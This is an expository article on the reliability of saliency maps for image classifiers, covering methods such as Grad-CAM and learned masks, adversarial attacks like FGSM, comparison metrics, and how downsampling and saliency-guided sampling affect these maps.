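# Reliability of saliency maps under adversarial perturbation and resolution reduction

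## What is a saliency map, and what would make one reliable?

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it matters, either to a classifier (a program that names what is in the image) or to a person looking at it. Researchers use these maps to check which part of a photograph a classifier relied on, to choose which regions get more pixels when pixels are limited, and to guide defences against tampered images. Both low resolution and tampering may make the map itself less reliable. Shrinking an image removes detail that the map may depend on. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, computed to make a model err. It can change the model's answer, and perhaps the map, without visibly changing the picture.

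An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A 224 × 224 colour photograph is represented by 150,528 numbers, and the classifier returns one score per class. A network trained on the ImageNet challenge, a photo collection used in many of the founding experiments, returns a thousand scores. Softmax, the last step, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Most classifiers in the founding experiments are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a coarse grid recording how strongly a visual pattern appears at each place.

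### Maps computed from the classifier

One of the earliest recipes for deep networks comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Nudge one pixel, and the score $S_c$ for class $c$ moves a little. The rate of that movement is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for all pixels at once. The map keeps the size of the gradient, drops its sign, and takes the largest of the values for red, green and blue (the index $q$):

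$$M_{ij} = \max_{q}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijq}}\right|$$

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out that the gradient of a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, is $w$ whatever the image, so a robin and a blank wall get the same map. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values fixes this for a linear classifier. In a deep network the gradient does vary with the image, but Fong and Vedaldi think the problem partly persists and explains why gradient maps scatter high scores over regions with nothing obvious in them.

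Class activation maps (CAMs) work on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that add up each channel over the whole grid and then take a weighted sum of the totals to get the class score. Write $a_{ki}$ for the activation of channel $k$ in grid cell $i$ and $w_{ck}$ for the weight of that channel in class $c$. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

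$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\sum_i a_{ki}\Big) = \sum_i M_c(i), \qquad \text{where } M_c(i) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,a_{ki}.$$

$M_c$ is the CAM. Its cells add up exactly to the class score (Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero), so each cell is that location's share of the score. The map is coarse, however. On a 224-pixel image, each cell of a 14 × 14 map is 16 pixels wide, and the standard GoogLeNet gave only a 7 × 7 map. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet to get the 14 × 14 map, and the error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, though classification got slightly worse.

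Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), doesn't need the particular architecture that CAM does. It weights each channel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, averaged over the grid. It then sets negative totals to zero, because they probably belong to other classes. The weights match CAM's on a network of the CAM type. Grad-CAM also works on any other convolutional classifier without retraining, which is probably a large part of why it became so common.

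### Learned masks and human attention

Another approach is to cover part of the image and measure how the classifier's score changes. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) distinguishes the smallest region that is enough on its own for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. The two can differ a lot. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was a small piece of face and whiskers that a person would struggle to recognise, yet the classifier gave "seal" more than 90%. The region to remove was far larger because it had to include every trace of the seals.

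Fong and Vedaldi searched for a mask image by image, with 300 rounds of optimisation for each. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to output the mask in one pass. Let $M$ be the mask, with values between 0 and 1. From the image $X$ it makes two edited pictures: $X_{\text{in}}$ keeps what lies inside the mask and replaces the rest with filler, and $X_{\text{out}}$ does the reverse. If $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $c$, and the Greek letters are fixed settings, the training loss is

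$$\alpha\,V(M) + \beta\,\bar{M} - \log p_c(X_{\text{in}}) + \gamma\,p_c(X_{\text{out}})^{\delta}.$$

$V$ is total variation, which is high for ragged masks, and $\bar{M}$ is the average mask value, so the first half of the formula favours smooth, small masks. The logarithm favours masks whose kept region the classifier still recognises as class $c$, and the final term penalises any evidence of $c$ left outside that region. The filler was a strong blur half the time and random colour with noise the other half, so the network could not tailor masks to one kind of filler.

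Two details of the training matter for reliability. First, masks are kept smooth partly because a mask can act as an adversarial perturbation. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that is almost invisible on a picture of a tabby cat and marks nothing of interest, but still destroys the classification. Second, the masking network takes a class as a second input, and when it was trained only with true labels, it learned to ignore them and mask the dominant object in the picture. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied an absent class 30% of the time, in which case only an empty mask gives a low loss.

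Once trained, the masking network no longer needs the classifier, and it processed more than a hundred images a second on hardware of the time. A perturbation computed against the classifier can then affect the map only through the pixels. The two networks are not fully separate, though, because half of the masking network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whose features may well resemble the classifier's. The masking network also needs a class as input, and if that class comes from a fooled classifier, it specifies the wrong object. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) drops the class input because in practice one often wants an explanation when no true label is available, rather than to guard against attacks.

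Saliency maps of human attention are defined without reference to a classifier. In salient object detection, a network predicts the outline of the object that stands out, and researchers compare it with a hand-drawn outline. In fixation prediction, the network predicts where people look, and the reference data come from eye trackers. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) used 300 photographs. Each of 39 people viewed each photograph for two seconds, long enough for four to six fixations. The researchers blurred the recorded points into a continuous map, partly to allow for measurement error.

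### Attacks, and what the attacker knows

The standard first example of an adversarial perturbation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For an image $x$ with true label $y$, a network with weights $\theta$, and the loss $J$ that training tries to reduce,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

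The attack moves each colour value up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes how to push the image towards a chosen wrong class, by subtracting the gradient of the loss for that class. Like the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, the attack uses one backward pass to the pixels, but it keeps only the sign of the gradient, whereas the map keeps only the size.

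Such small steps work because their effects add up across many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs, $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, changes no person would notice shift the output by about 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

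FGSM is designed for speed and does not find the smallest change that fools the classifier, as Carlini and Wagner stressed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Three stronger attacks are common in the saliency literature. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each step brings the image back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps to the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats until the label changes, so it produces a small perturbation instead of using all of a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to balance the size of the perturbation against the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

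How much an adversarial perturbation threatens a system depends on what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on another model and hopes it carries over, which it often does. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with one hardened by including attacked images in its training. The hardened network misclassified 19.6% of the images perturbed using the ordinary one, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the images perturbed using the hardened one.

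The hardened network's error on perturbations computed from its own gradients was 17.9%, slightly lower than on those borrowed from another network, although an attacker with full knowledge would be expected to do better. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports the same reversal in later work and attributes it to gradient masking, in which training leaves the gradient near an image uninformative without removing the weakness. An attack that follows the gradient then fails while one computed on another network succeeds, so white-box access does not guarantee a hard test.

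An adaptive attacker knows both the model and the defence. If the defence blurs everything outside the peak of a saliency map, the attacker looks for a perturbation that survives the blur or moves the peak. A map-targeted attack aims to change the map itself and may leave the predicted class unchanged. An adversarial patch is a visible, confined region, such as a printed sticker, whose pixels may change by any amount. A saliency map is more likely to highlight a patch than an FGSM perturbation, because FGSM spreads its changes over the whole picture.

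### Three kinds of accuracy

When a paper calls a saliency map accurate, it may mean that the map locates the object, that it marks what the classifier used, or that it helps some later step. A map can meet one of these standards and fail another, and much of the disagreement over whether maps remain accurate under attack is about which standard to use.

Researchers usually test how well a map locates an object by drawing a box around the map's high-scoring region and counting a hit if that box and a hand-drawn one overlap by more than half of their combined area. Dabkowski and Gal tabulated errors for maps of GoogLeNet on ImageNet, with 36.9% for their masking network, 41.7% for input gradients, 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 48.1% for CAM. A fixed box covering the middle half of the picture had an error of 46.3%, lower than CAM's. Photographers centre their subjects, so a map can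 score fairly well on this test while containing little information about the image.

Faithfulness to the classifier is harder to measure because nobody has the true answer to compare a map with. Researchers usually alter regions of the image instead and record how the classifier's score changes. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a photograph of a truck. Another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but when they perturbed the bumper, the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper could hardly have been raising the score. Selvaraju and colleagues slid a covering square over 2,510 images and ranked locations by the change in score. The rank correlation was weak even for Grad-CAM, at 0.254, and lower for CAM (0.208) and guided backpropagation (0.168), a variant of the gradient map.

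Little has changed in the decade since. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. It cites a comparison of six of these methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no such method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements at once. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a map is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, such as what counts as "removing" a pixel. That seems right, and it limits how much we can infer from any claim that an attack has made a map less faithful.

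An invented example shows how an attack can affect a saliency map's location and its faithfulness differently. A CAM has four cells and two channels, one responding to fur and one to smooth metal. The class "dog" has a weight of 1 on the fur channel, "airliner" has a weight of 1 on the metal channel, and the dog is in the third cell.

| | Fur channel | Metal channel | Dog score | Airliner score |
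|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Attacked image | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 4, 0, 0) | 2 | 5 |

After the attack, the classifier outputs "airliner", and the CAM for airliner is (1, 4, 0, 0). These cells add up to the airliner score of 5, so the map shows exactly where on the grid the score arose, although each activation depends on a wide patch of pixels. The map doesn't highlight the dog at all. The CAM for "dog" is (0, 0, 2, 0), which highlights the dog but doesn't explain the mistake.

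Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until the VGG-16 classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the breed of dog, about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM maps for the boxer and the cat still highlighted the right animals, which they took as evidence of robustness to adversarial noise. But the example shows only that the maps still located the animals in one photograph, for someone who already knew which animals to request maps for.

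Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argued instead that a map should change when an attack changes the classifier's decision. For most methods, they found that the maps of the predicted class looked the same before and after an attack. They modified guided backpropagation by subtracting the map of one class from the map of another. On a picture of a sheepdog, the modified map highlighted the head when the classifier was right, and the background and parts of the body after the attack changed its prediction. When they altered the pixels of attacked images in order of their saliency scores, accuracy recovered further with their map than with the others. The modified map was therefore more faithful to the classifier, but less useful for locating the dog after an attack. Gu and Tresp acknowledge that their test assumed an attacker unaware of the method.

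A saliency map's usefulness depends on what it is used for. Dabkowski and Gal proposed measuring it directly by cropping the image to the tightest rectangle around the salient region, enlarging the crop to the classifier's input size, and classifying it. If the rectangle covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the classifier assigns probability $p$ to the right class, the score is $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p$, and lower is better. For GoogLeNet, the whole image scored 1.366, the central box 0.645, the gradient map 0.451, the masking network 0.318 and hand-drawn boxes 0.284. A map that scores well on this measure could still fail to guide a defence, which needs a different kind of usefulness.

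### Scores for comparing two maps

Comparing an attacked saliency map with a clean one, or either with the ground truth, requires a metric, and the conclusion depends on which metric is used. Five of the common metrics come from fixation prediction, where Bylinskii and colleagues analyzed how each behaves.

The correlation coefficient (CC) is the Pearson correlation between the cells of the two maps. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the points people looked at. The next three scores treat each map as a probability distribution over cells. Similarity (SIM) adds up the smaller of the two values in each cell. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence sums $Q_i \log(Q_i/P_i)$ over the cells, where $Q$ is the ground truth and $P$ is the map, and it grows without bound as $P_i$ approaches 0 in a cell where $Q_i$ is positive.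 Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance. Studies of adversarial attacks often add top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring cells that the two maps have in common.

In this example, a row of four cells has a truth of (0, 0, 1, 0), a clean map of (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) and an attacked map of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). To compute CC for the attacked map, we subtract the mean of 0.25 from every cell, which gives (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25) for the truth and (−0.15, 0.15, 0.15, −0.15) for the attacked map. The products of matching cells add up to 0.15, and the squares add up to 0.75 for the truth and 0.09 for the attacked map, so CC is $0.15/\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.09}$, or about 0.58. The other scores follow from their definitions, with natural logarithms and one unit of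 distance between neighbouring cells.

| Score against the truth | Perfect match | Clean map | Attacked map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| NSS | 1.73 (for this truth) | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| SIM | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| KL | 0 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| EMD | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 1 | tie: 0 or 1 |

The clean map has a CC of 1 even though 30% of its weight is in the wrong cells. CC and NSS ignore changes in contrast and brightness, so the nearly flat map (0.24, 0.24, 0.28, 0.24) would also get the maximum score on both, while its SIM would be 0.28. Top-1 overlap, by contrast, can be too sensitive to small changes. If 0.01 of the weight moves from the third cell of the attacked map to the second, the tie between them is broken and the overlap is 0, while CC falls only to 0.54.

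KL is especially sensitive to sparse maps. Bylinskii and colleagues took the true fixation maps and set a quarter of the salient pixels to zero. CC was still 0.85, but KL rose to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map. EMD hardly changed because there was nearly always some weight nearby to fill the gap.

On those 300 photographs, a single person's fixations predicted everyone else's with a CC of 0.53, and a plain blob in the middle of the frame scored 0.38. A CC of 0.58 is therefore quite good for predicting human gaze, but it is a large loss between a map and its own attacked version, where 1 is attainable. Rankings also depend on the score. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) found that a differently shaped map does best on each score, and that maps from different models tuned for one score looked more alike than maps from a single model tuned for different scores.

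All six scores need a reference map, and studies of attacks often use the clean map because nothing better is available. The scores then measure only stability, so a map that is wrong in the same way before and after the attack has a CC of 1.

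## Can a saliency model still find the important regions in a shrunken image?

The answer depends on the resolution of both the image given to the saliency model and the map it returns. A ResNet classifier shrinks each side of its input by a factor of 32 by the last convolutional layer, so a 224 × 224 image yields a 7 × 7 map. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that when Grad-CAM enlarges such a map to the size of the image, interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values. The same network would reduce a 64 × 64 image to a 2 × 2 map. A learned saliency model that ends in upsampling layers can return a 64 × 64 map of that image, but those layers can't restore detail that the image has lost.

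Vision transformers have coarse maps too. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a token, a list of numbers. Some then merge tokens between layers. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for tracing a transformer's prediction back to the input, treats all such steps as one operation that turns a group of neighbouring tokens into a single token. Merging each 2 × 2 group of patches leaves the map with a quarter as many cells.

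### What shrinking removes

Uniform downsampling blurs the image and then keeps fewer samples. When an image shrinks from 512 pixels to 64 on each side, each new pixel replaces a block of roughly 8 × 8 old ones, and any pattern that repeats more often than every 16 old pixels disappears. Much of what identifies an object is fine detail of this kind, such as lettering or the texture of fur.

A shrunken image often still shows where an object is, because that depends on the average difference between the object and its surroundings. Suppose shrinking averages each 8 × 8 block of pixels into one. A black dog 160 pixels long on a pale lawn becomes a dark smudge 20 pixels long. The breed may be unrecognisable, but the smudge still stands out in the right place. A black bird of 4 × 4 pixels within one block fills only 16 of its 64 pixels, so only a quarter of the bird's contrast remains. A finely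 striped object whose average brightness matches the background vanishes at any size. Shrinking should therefore do most harm to maps of small or finely textured objects.

### Where people look in small images

The most complete measurements come from human viewers. In *Fixations on Low-Resolution Images*, Judd, Durand and Torralba (2011) reduced 168 photographs to eight heights between 4 and 512 pixels, then enlarged them all to the same size on screen. Eight of the 64 participants viewed each version for three seconds, and nobody saw the same photograph at more than one resolution.

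The researchers built a fixation map from seven viewers and tested how well it predicted where another viewer looked. Their score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the map ranks a place the viewer looked at above a place the viewer didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. As a baseline they used a blob in the middle of the frame. These are the results for each viewer's first four fixations:

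| Image height (pixels) | Gaze at this size predicting gaze at 512 | Gaze at this size predicting gaze at the same size | Central blob predicting gaze at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 128 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

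Judd and colleagues note that 64 pixels is enough to get about 85% of the way from the worst score, 0.79, to the best, 0.92. But the central blob is a better baseline than the worst score, because it scores 0.84 on the 512-pixel images without using any information about the picture. A real fixation map beats that baseline by 0.08 at full size, 0.06 at 64 pixels, 0.03 at 32 and 0.01 at 16. These differences are between rounded numbers, but they suggest that more than half of the useful information is lost by 32 pixels.

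The third column of the table shows that people agree with each other as well at 16 pixels as at 512, but at 16 pixels the central blob predicts where they look almost as well as other viewers do. They agree largely because they all look at the middle. High agreement among viewers of a small image is therefore weak evidence that its important regions are still visible.

The limit also varies with the picture. One of the researchers judged the smallest size at which each photograph made sense. Photographs with one large object or a simple landscape needed 16 to 32 pixels, and those full of small details needed 64 to 128. Viewers looked at text or a small dog only when the resolution was high enough to make it out. A thumbnail may therefore fail on the details that a system would need to examine more closely.

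Judd and colleagues also ran several saliency models of the time on images of the same sizes. The models generally improved with resolution, but those without a built-in preference for the centre did worse than the central blob. All of these models predate the deep networks that now dominate fixation prediction, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full series of sizes with a current model.

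### Saliency models trained on small grey images

In *Saliency Preservation in Low-Resolution Grayscale Images*, Yohanandan, Dyer and colleagues (2017) also removed colour, because peripheral vision is blurry and nearly colourless yet still guides the eye to whatever deserves a closer look. They chose a height of 64 pixels based on the earlier results from Judd and colleagues.

The greyscale conversion weights red, green and blue light by 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. This keeps perceived brightness but can erase an object that differs from its background only in hue. For example, a pure red berry at full intensity and a pure green leaf at 30% intensity become almost the same grey.

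In the first of three experiments, Yohanandan and colleagues showed 18 people 20 photographs from CAT2000, a public eye-tracking collection, reduced from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 120 × 64. They compared the resulting fixation maps with those that CAT2000 supplies for the originals. At the widest blur they applied to the maps, the correlation coefficient (CC) reached 0.92 and the similarity score (SIM) 0.85. That blur had a standard deviation of about 100 pixels, more than three times the 30 pixels that correspond to one degree of visual angle. Blurring two maps that much makes them more alike, and the experiment did not include a central blob for comparison.

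The second experiment measured agreement among 35 people on ten images from the web and found no significant difference between the original and reduced versions. Ten images are too few to rule out a modest loss, and the central bias could produce the same result.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained one saliency network on 512 × 512 colour images and another of the same design on 64 × 64 grey ones, using 1,800 CAT2000 images for training and 200 for testing. They scored both networks against where people had looked in the full-size originals. The networks did not differ significantly on any of the four metrics, which included CC and SIM. The small-image network trained more than 14 times faster and produced a map in 12 milliseconds, compared with 114 for the other network.

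So a network can predict gaze on a full-size photograph about as well from a tiny grey copy as from a larger colour one. The experiment doesn't show how small the copy can get before the predictions fail, because it includes only one reduced size. It also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of colour.

In a follow-up, *Fast Efficient Object Detection Using Selective Attention*, Yohanandan, Song and colleagues (2018) varied the image size. They replaced human gaze with labelled objects because people don't look at every object a detector needs to find. They took five themed subsets of COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects, and counted every labelled object as salient. For each subset, they trained a separate network at each of six sizes from 16 × 16 to 512 × 512 pixels. The networks' maps propose regions that a classifier could examine. The score was the overlap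 between the proposed and true regions, divided by their combined area.

The best image size depended on the subset, and the researchers caution against expecting one size to suit all datasets. They defined the best size as the smallest whose score did not differ significantly from the highest score. This definition favours small images when the test set is small or noisy, because real differences then fail to reach significance.

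The 512-pixel network did significantly worse than the best network on three of the five subsets (sky, containers and street scenes). Yohanandan and colleagues suggest that too much class-specific detail makes it harder to learn what objects have in common. Another possible reason is that every network had the same filters and depth, so at 512 pixels each output value drew on a much smaller part of the scene. If so, a network designed for large images might not lose any accuracy.

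Shrinking the images from 512 pixels to 64 or 128 cut computation from about $10^9$ operations per image to $10^7$, and the network processed around 500 images a second. Yohanandan and colleagues compare this speed with that of complete detectors such as YOLO, which processed 9 images a second. But YOLO also names each object and draws a box around it, whereas the saliency network needs a later classifier to name the objects and can merge overlapping ones into one region.

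### Sharpening a coarse map

CAMERAS addresses the resolution of the saliency map rather than that of the image. It uses the fact that each cell in a ResNet's final grid always covers an area 32 input pixels across. If we enlarge a 224-pixel image to 1,000 pixels, the grid grows from 7 × 7 to roughly 31 × 31, and each cell covers an area about 7 pixels across in the original. The network then produces outputs at more positions, although enlarging the image adds no information.

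The method feeds the classifier copies of the image at several sizes, up to about 1,000 pixels in seven steps. It discards any copy for which the predicted class changes. For the rest, it takes the last convolutional layer's activations and the gradients of the class score, stretches both to the original image size, and averages them over the copies. With $\bar{A}_k$ for the averaged activations of channel $k$, $\bar{G}_k$ for the averaged gradients, and $\odot$ for multiplication cell by cell, the map is

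$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar{G}_k \odot \bar{A}_k\Big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A final step rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the grid, which reduces noise but discards the information about where they were large. CAMERAS averages over image sizes instead, which also reduces noise but keeps that information.

Jalwana and colleagues tested the maps with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point falls inside the object. With ResNet-50 on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 57.3%, the best earlier method 58.5% and CAMERAS 69.9%. CAMERAS therefore missed 30.1% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the best earlier method, which is the paper's reported 27.5% reduction in error. With the older VGG-16 network, the gain over Grad-CAM was only 1.2 points on COCO, and CAMERAS scored slightly lower on the PASCAL VOC dataset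 (86.2% against 86.6%).

The pointing game considers only a map's peak, so it doesn't measure how well the map follows an object's outline. To measure that, the researchers introduced a density score, which is higher when a map marks little of the image but keeps the classifier confident. On ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20, compared with 2.33 for Grad-CAM.

Jalwana and colleagues also argue mathematically that larger copies must give maps at least as accurate as the original size does, because a map that needs less stretching has less interpolation error. This doesn't show that a network trained on 224-pixel images responds sensibly to an object four times its usual size, and the check on the predicted class is only a partial safeguard. The largest copy also has about 20 times as many pixels as the original, so producing the sharper map takes much more computation. If the image were a real thumbnail,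 CAMERAS could refine the grid, but it couldn't recover the missing bird.

### Attention maps in current models

Recent tests mostly use the attention weights of transformers, which control how much information each token draws from the others. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, studied DINO, a transformer trained on unlabeled images. They shrank 224-pixel ImageNet pictures to 128, 112 and 96 pixels, which reduced the attention map from 14 × 14 cells to 8 × 8, 7 × 7 and 6 × 6. They then revealed to a classifier a 48-pixel square of the original picture at the map's highest point, suppressed that part of the map, and repeated the process for up to ten squares.

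Accuracy with the 8 × 8 map stayed close to accuracy with the full map. It fell a little further at the smaller sizes but remained well above accuracy with randomly placed squares. Choosing squares near the centre would probably beat random placement too, so this is a fairly easy test to pass. Because the image and the map shrank together, we can't tell from this experiment which of the two caused the small loss.

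Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are a harder case. Many shrink large photographs before processing them, and *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of their errors on fine detail. But more input pixels don't guarantee a better saliency map. When the researchers padded an image with blank space, attention in Qwen2-VL-2B spread into the blank regions, although the object had not changed.

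*Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models' attention peaked on the object in the question, using single images of 336 to 512 pixels. For Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO, average attention peaked in the top-left corner 89% of the time and on the object only 9.7% of the time, below the 19.3% expected from a random choice. The corner is an attention sink, a token that attracts attention whatever the question. Reading the same attention differently largely fixes this failure, so low resolution doesn't explain it. Fu and colleagues compared attention under the question with attention under a generic request to describe the image, and gave more weight to the layers where the question shifted attention most. Across six models, this raised the average share of peaks on the object from 22% to 72%.

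On V\*, a benchmark with small targets, the improved peaks hit the target only 21% of the time, but they were still useful. Fu and colleagues cropped a window one third as wide and high as the original image and gave it to Qwen3-VL-8B along with the whole picture. The crop contained the target 54% of the time with the improved map, compared with 2% with average attention. Accuracy rose from 47.6% without a crop to 64.9% with the improved map's crop. The model could often locate a detail in the small image even when it couldn't read it there.

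### Why agreement with gaze isn't enough

Much of the evidence for small images is based on human gaze, and people may not look at the regions a classifier needs. In a photograph of an angler holding up a trout, people may well look first at the angler's face, even though the label is "trout".

Dallain and colleagues tested this by using different maps to choose the squares. UNISAL, a network trained to predict fixations, predicts human gaze better than DINO's attention does. But the classifier was about 5% more accurate with DINO's maps than with UNISAL's throughout the sequence of squares. A separate ResNet-50 also did best on the crops chosen with DINO's maps, so the advantage did not come only from matching DINO's maps with its own classifier.

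In some pictures, the classifier needed more squares to name the object even though the first square contained all of it, perhaps because the classifier relied on the surroundings or because cropping itself disrupted the classification. The saliency sampler trains the saliency model directly on the classifier's errors instead of using gaze as a stand-in for what the classifier needs.

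## Does a low-resolution classifier do better when a saliency model chooses its pixels?

It usually does, provided that a larger original is available to sample from. Most classifiers take an input of about 224 by 224 pixels. Uniform downsampling spreads those pixels evenly over the photograph, so an empty sky gets as many per square centimetre as the bird in it. *Learning to Zoom* (Recasens, Kellnhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the saliency sampler, which shrinks the photograph unevenly so that the regions that matter to the task get more of the pixels.

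### How the saliency sampler works

The sampler first makes an ordinary thumbnail. A saliency network, built from the first layers of a ResNet-18, turns the thumbnail into a grid of scores. A softmax scales the scores to add up to one, which gives the saliency map $S$. The sampler then fills a new image of the same size as the thumbnail. For each pixel $(x, y)$, it computes a position $(u, v)$ in the original photograph and takes the colour from there. The classifier receives only this new image.

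Ideally, each region would fill a share of the new image equal to its share of the saliency. In one dimension this is easy. With positions running from 0 to 1, pixel $x$ should take its colour from the point $u$ that has a fraction $x$ of the total saliency to its left. If the left quarter of a row holds half of the saliency, it then gets half of the pixels. In two dimensions the usual solutions take too much computation, so Recasens and colleagues use an approximation in which every cell $(x', y')$ of the map pulls nearby samples towards itself:

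$$u(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{x',y'} S(x',y')\,k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\,x'}{\sum_{x',y'} S(x',y')\,k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)}, \qquad v(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{x',y'} S(x',y')\,k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\,y'}{\sum_{x',y'} S(x',y')\,k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)}.$$

Each formula is a weighted average of the cells' positions. A cell gets more weight if its saliency is high or if it is close to $(x, y)$. The kernel $k$, which measures closeness, is a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a third of the map's width.

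Take a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The standard deviation is 5/3 of a cell, so the kernel is 1 at distance 0, then 0.84, 0.49, 0.20 and 0.06 at distances 1 to 4. Suppose that all five cells are equally salient, in which case the sampler ought to leave the row alone. For the first output pixel it computes

$$u(1) \approx \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0.84 \cdot 2 + 0.49 \cdot 3 + 0.20 \cdot 4 + 0.06 \cdot 5}{1 + 0.84 + 0.49 + 0.20 + 0.06} \approx 2.0.$$

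All the neighbours of cell 1 lie to its right, so the average lands a whole cell too far right. At the other end it lands a whole cell too far left, so the samples bunch up in the middle of the row. Recasens and colleagues correct this by padding the map with copies of its border values, which pull the averages outwards. The table uses five extra cells on each side. In its last two rows, cell 4 is six times as salient as each of the others.

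| Position sampled for output pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal saliency, no padding | 2.02 | 2.47 | 3.00 | 3.53 | 3.98 |
| Equal saliency, padding | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Cell 4 salient, no padding | 2.57 | 3.11 | 3.53 | 3.81 | 3.99 |
| Cell 4 salient, padding | 1.58 | 2.74 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

With padding, the samples around cell 4 are half a cell apart, so the object there appears at twice its normal size. On the far left they are slightly more than a cell apart, so that part of the row shrinks. The zoom also cuts off the edges of the row, because no sample now falls left of 1.58 or right of 4.50.

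Every step from the thumbnail to the classifier's output has a gradient, so the saliency network and the classifier can train together on the classifier's errors, without anyone marking the important regions. Early in training, Recasens and colleagues also blurred the resampled image before passing it to the classifier. A small detail survives the blur only if the sampler has enlarged it, so the saliency network learns to zoom in further. This improved the final accuracy, even though they later removed the blur.

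### What the sampler gained

The main test used iNaturalist, a set of photographs of 5,089 animal species, many of which differ only in small markings. The classifier was a ResNet-101 with an input of 227 × 227 pixels. Top-1 accuracy is how often its first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right species is among its first five guesses.

| How the classifier's input was made | Top-1 | Top-5 |
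|---|---|---|
| Uniform downsampling | 60% | 83% |
| A network predicts the sampling positions directly, with no saliency map | 61% | 83% |
| Crop around the peak of a class activation map (CAM) | 62% | 84% |
| Saliency sampler | 65% | 86% |

The system in the second row also had an additional network and access to the larger original, but it gained only one point, so neither advantage can account for the sampler's five-point gain. Predicting the positions through a saliency map seems to make the problem much easier to learn.

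The CAM crop comes closer to the sampler, trailing it by three points. A crop enlarges one rectangle evenly, whereas the sampler can enlarge a bird's head and its wing bars separately and still keep some of the surroundings. Recasens and colleagues think this flexibility explains the difference. Training may explain some of it too, because the sampler's classifier was trained on warped images, while the classifier given the crops was apparently trained on whole ones.

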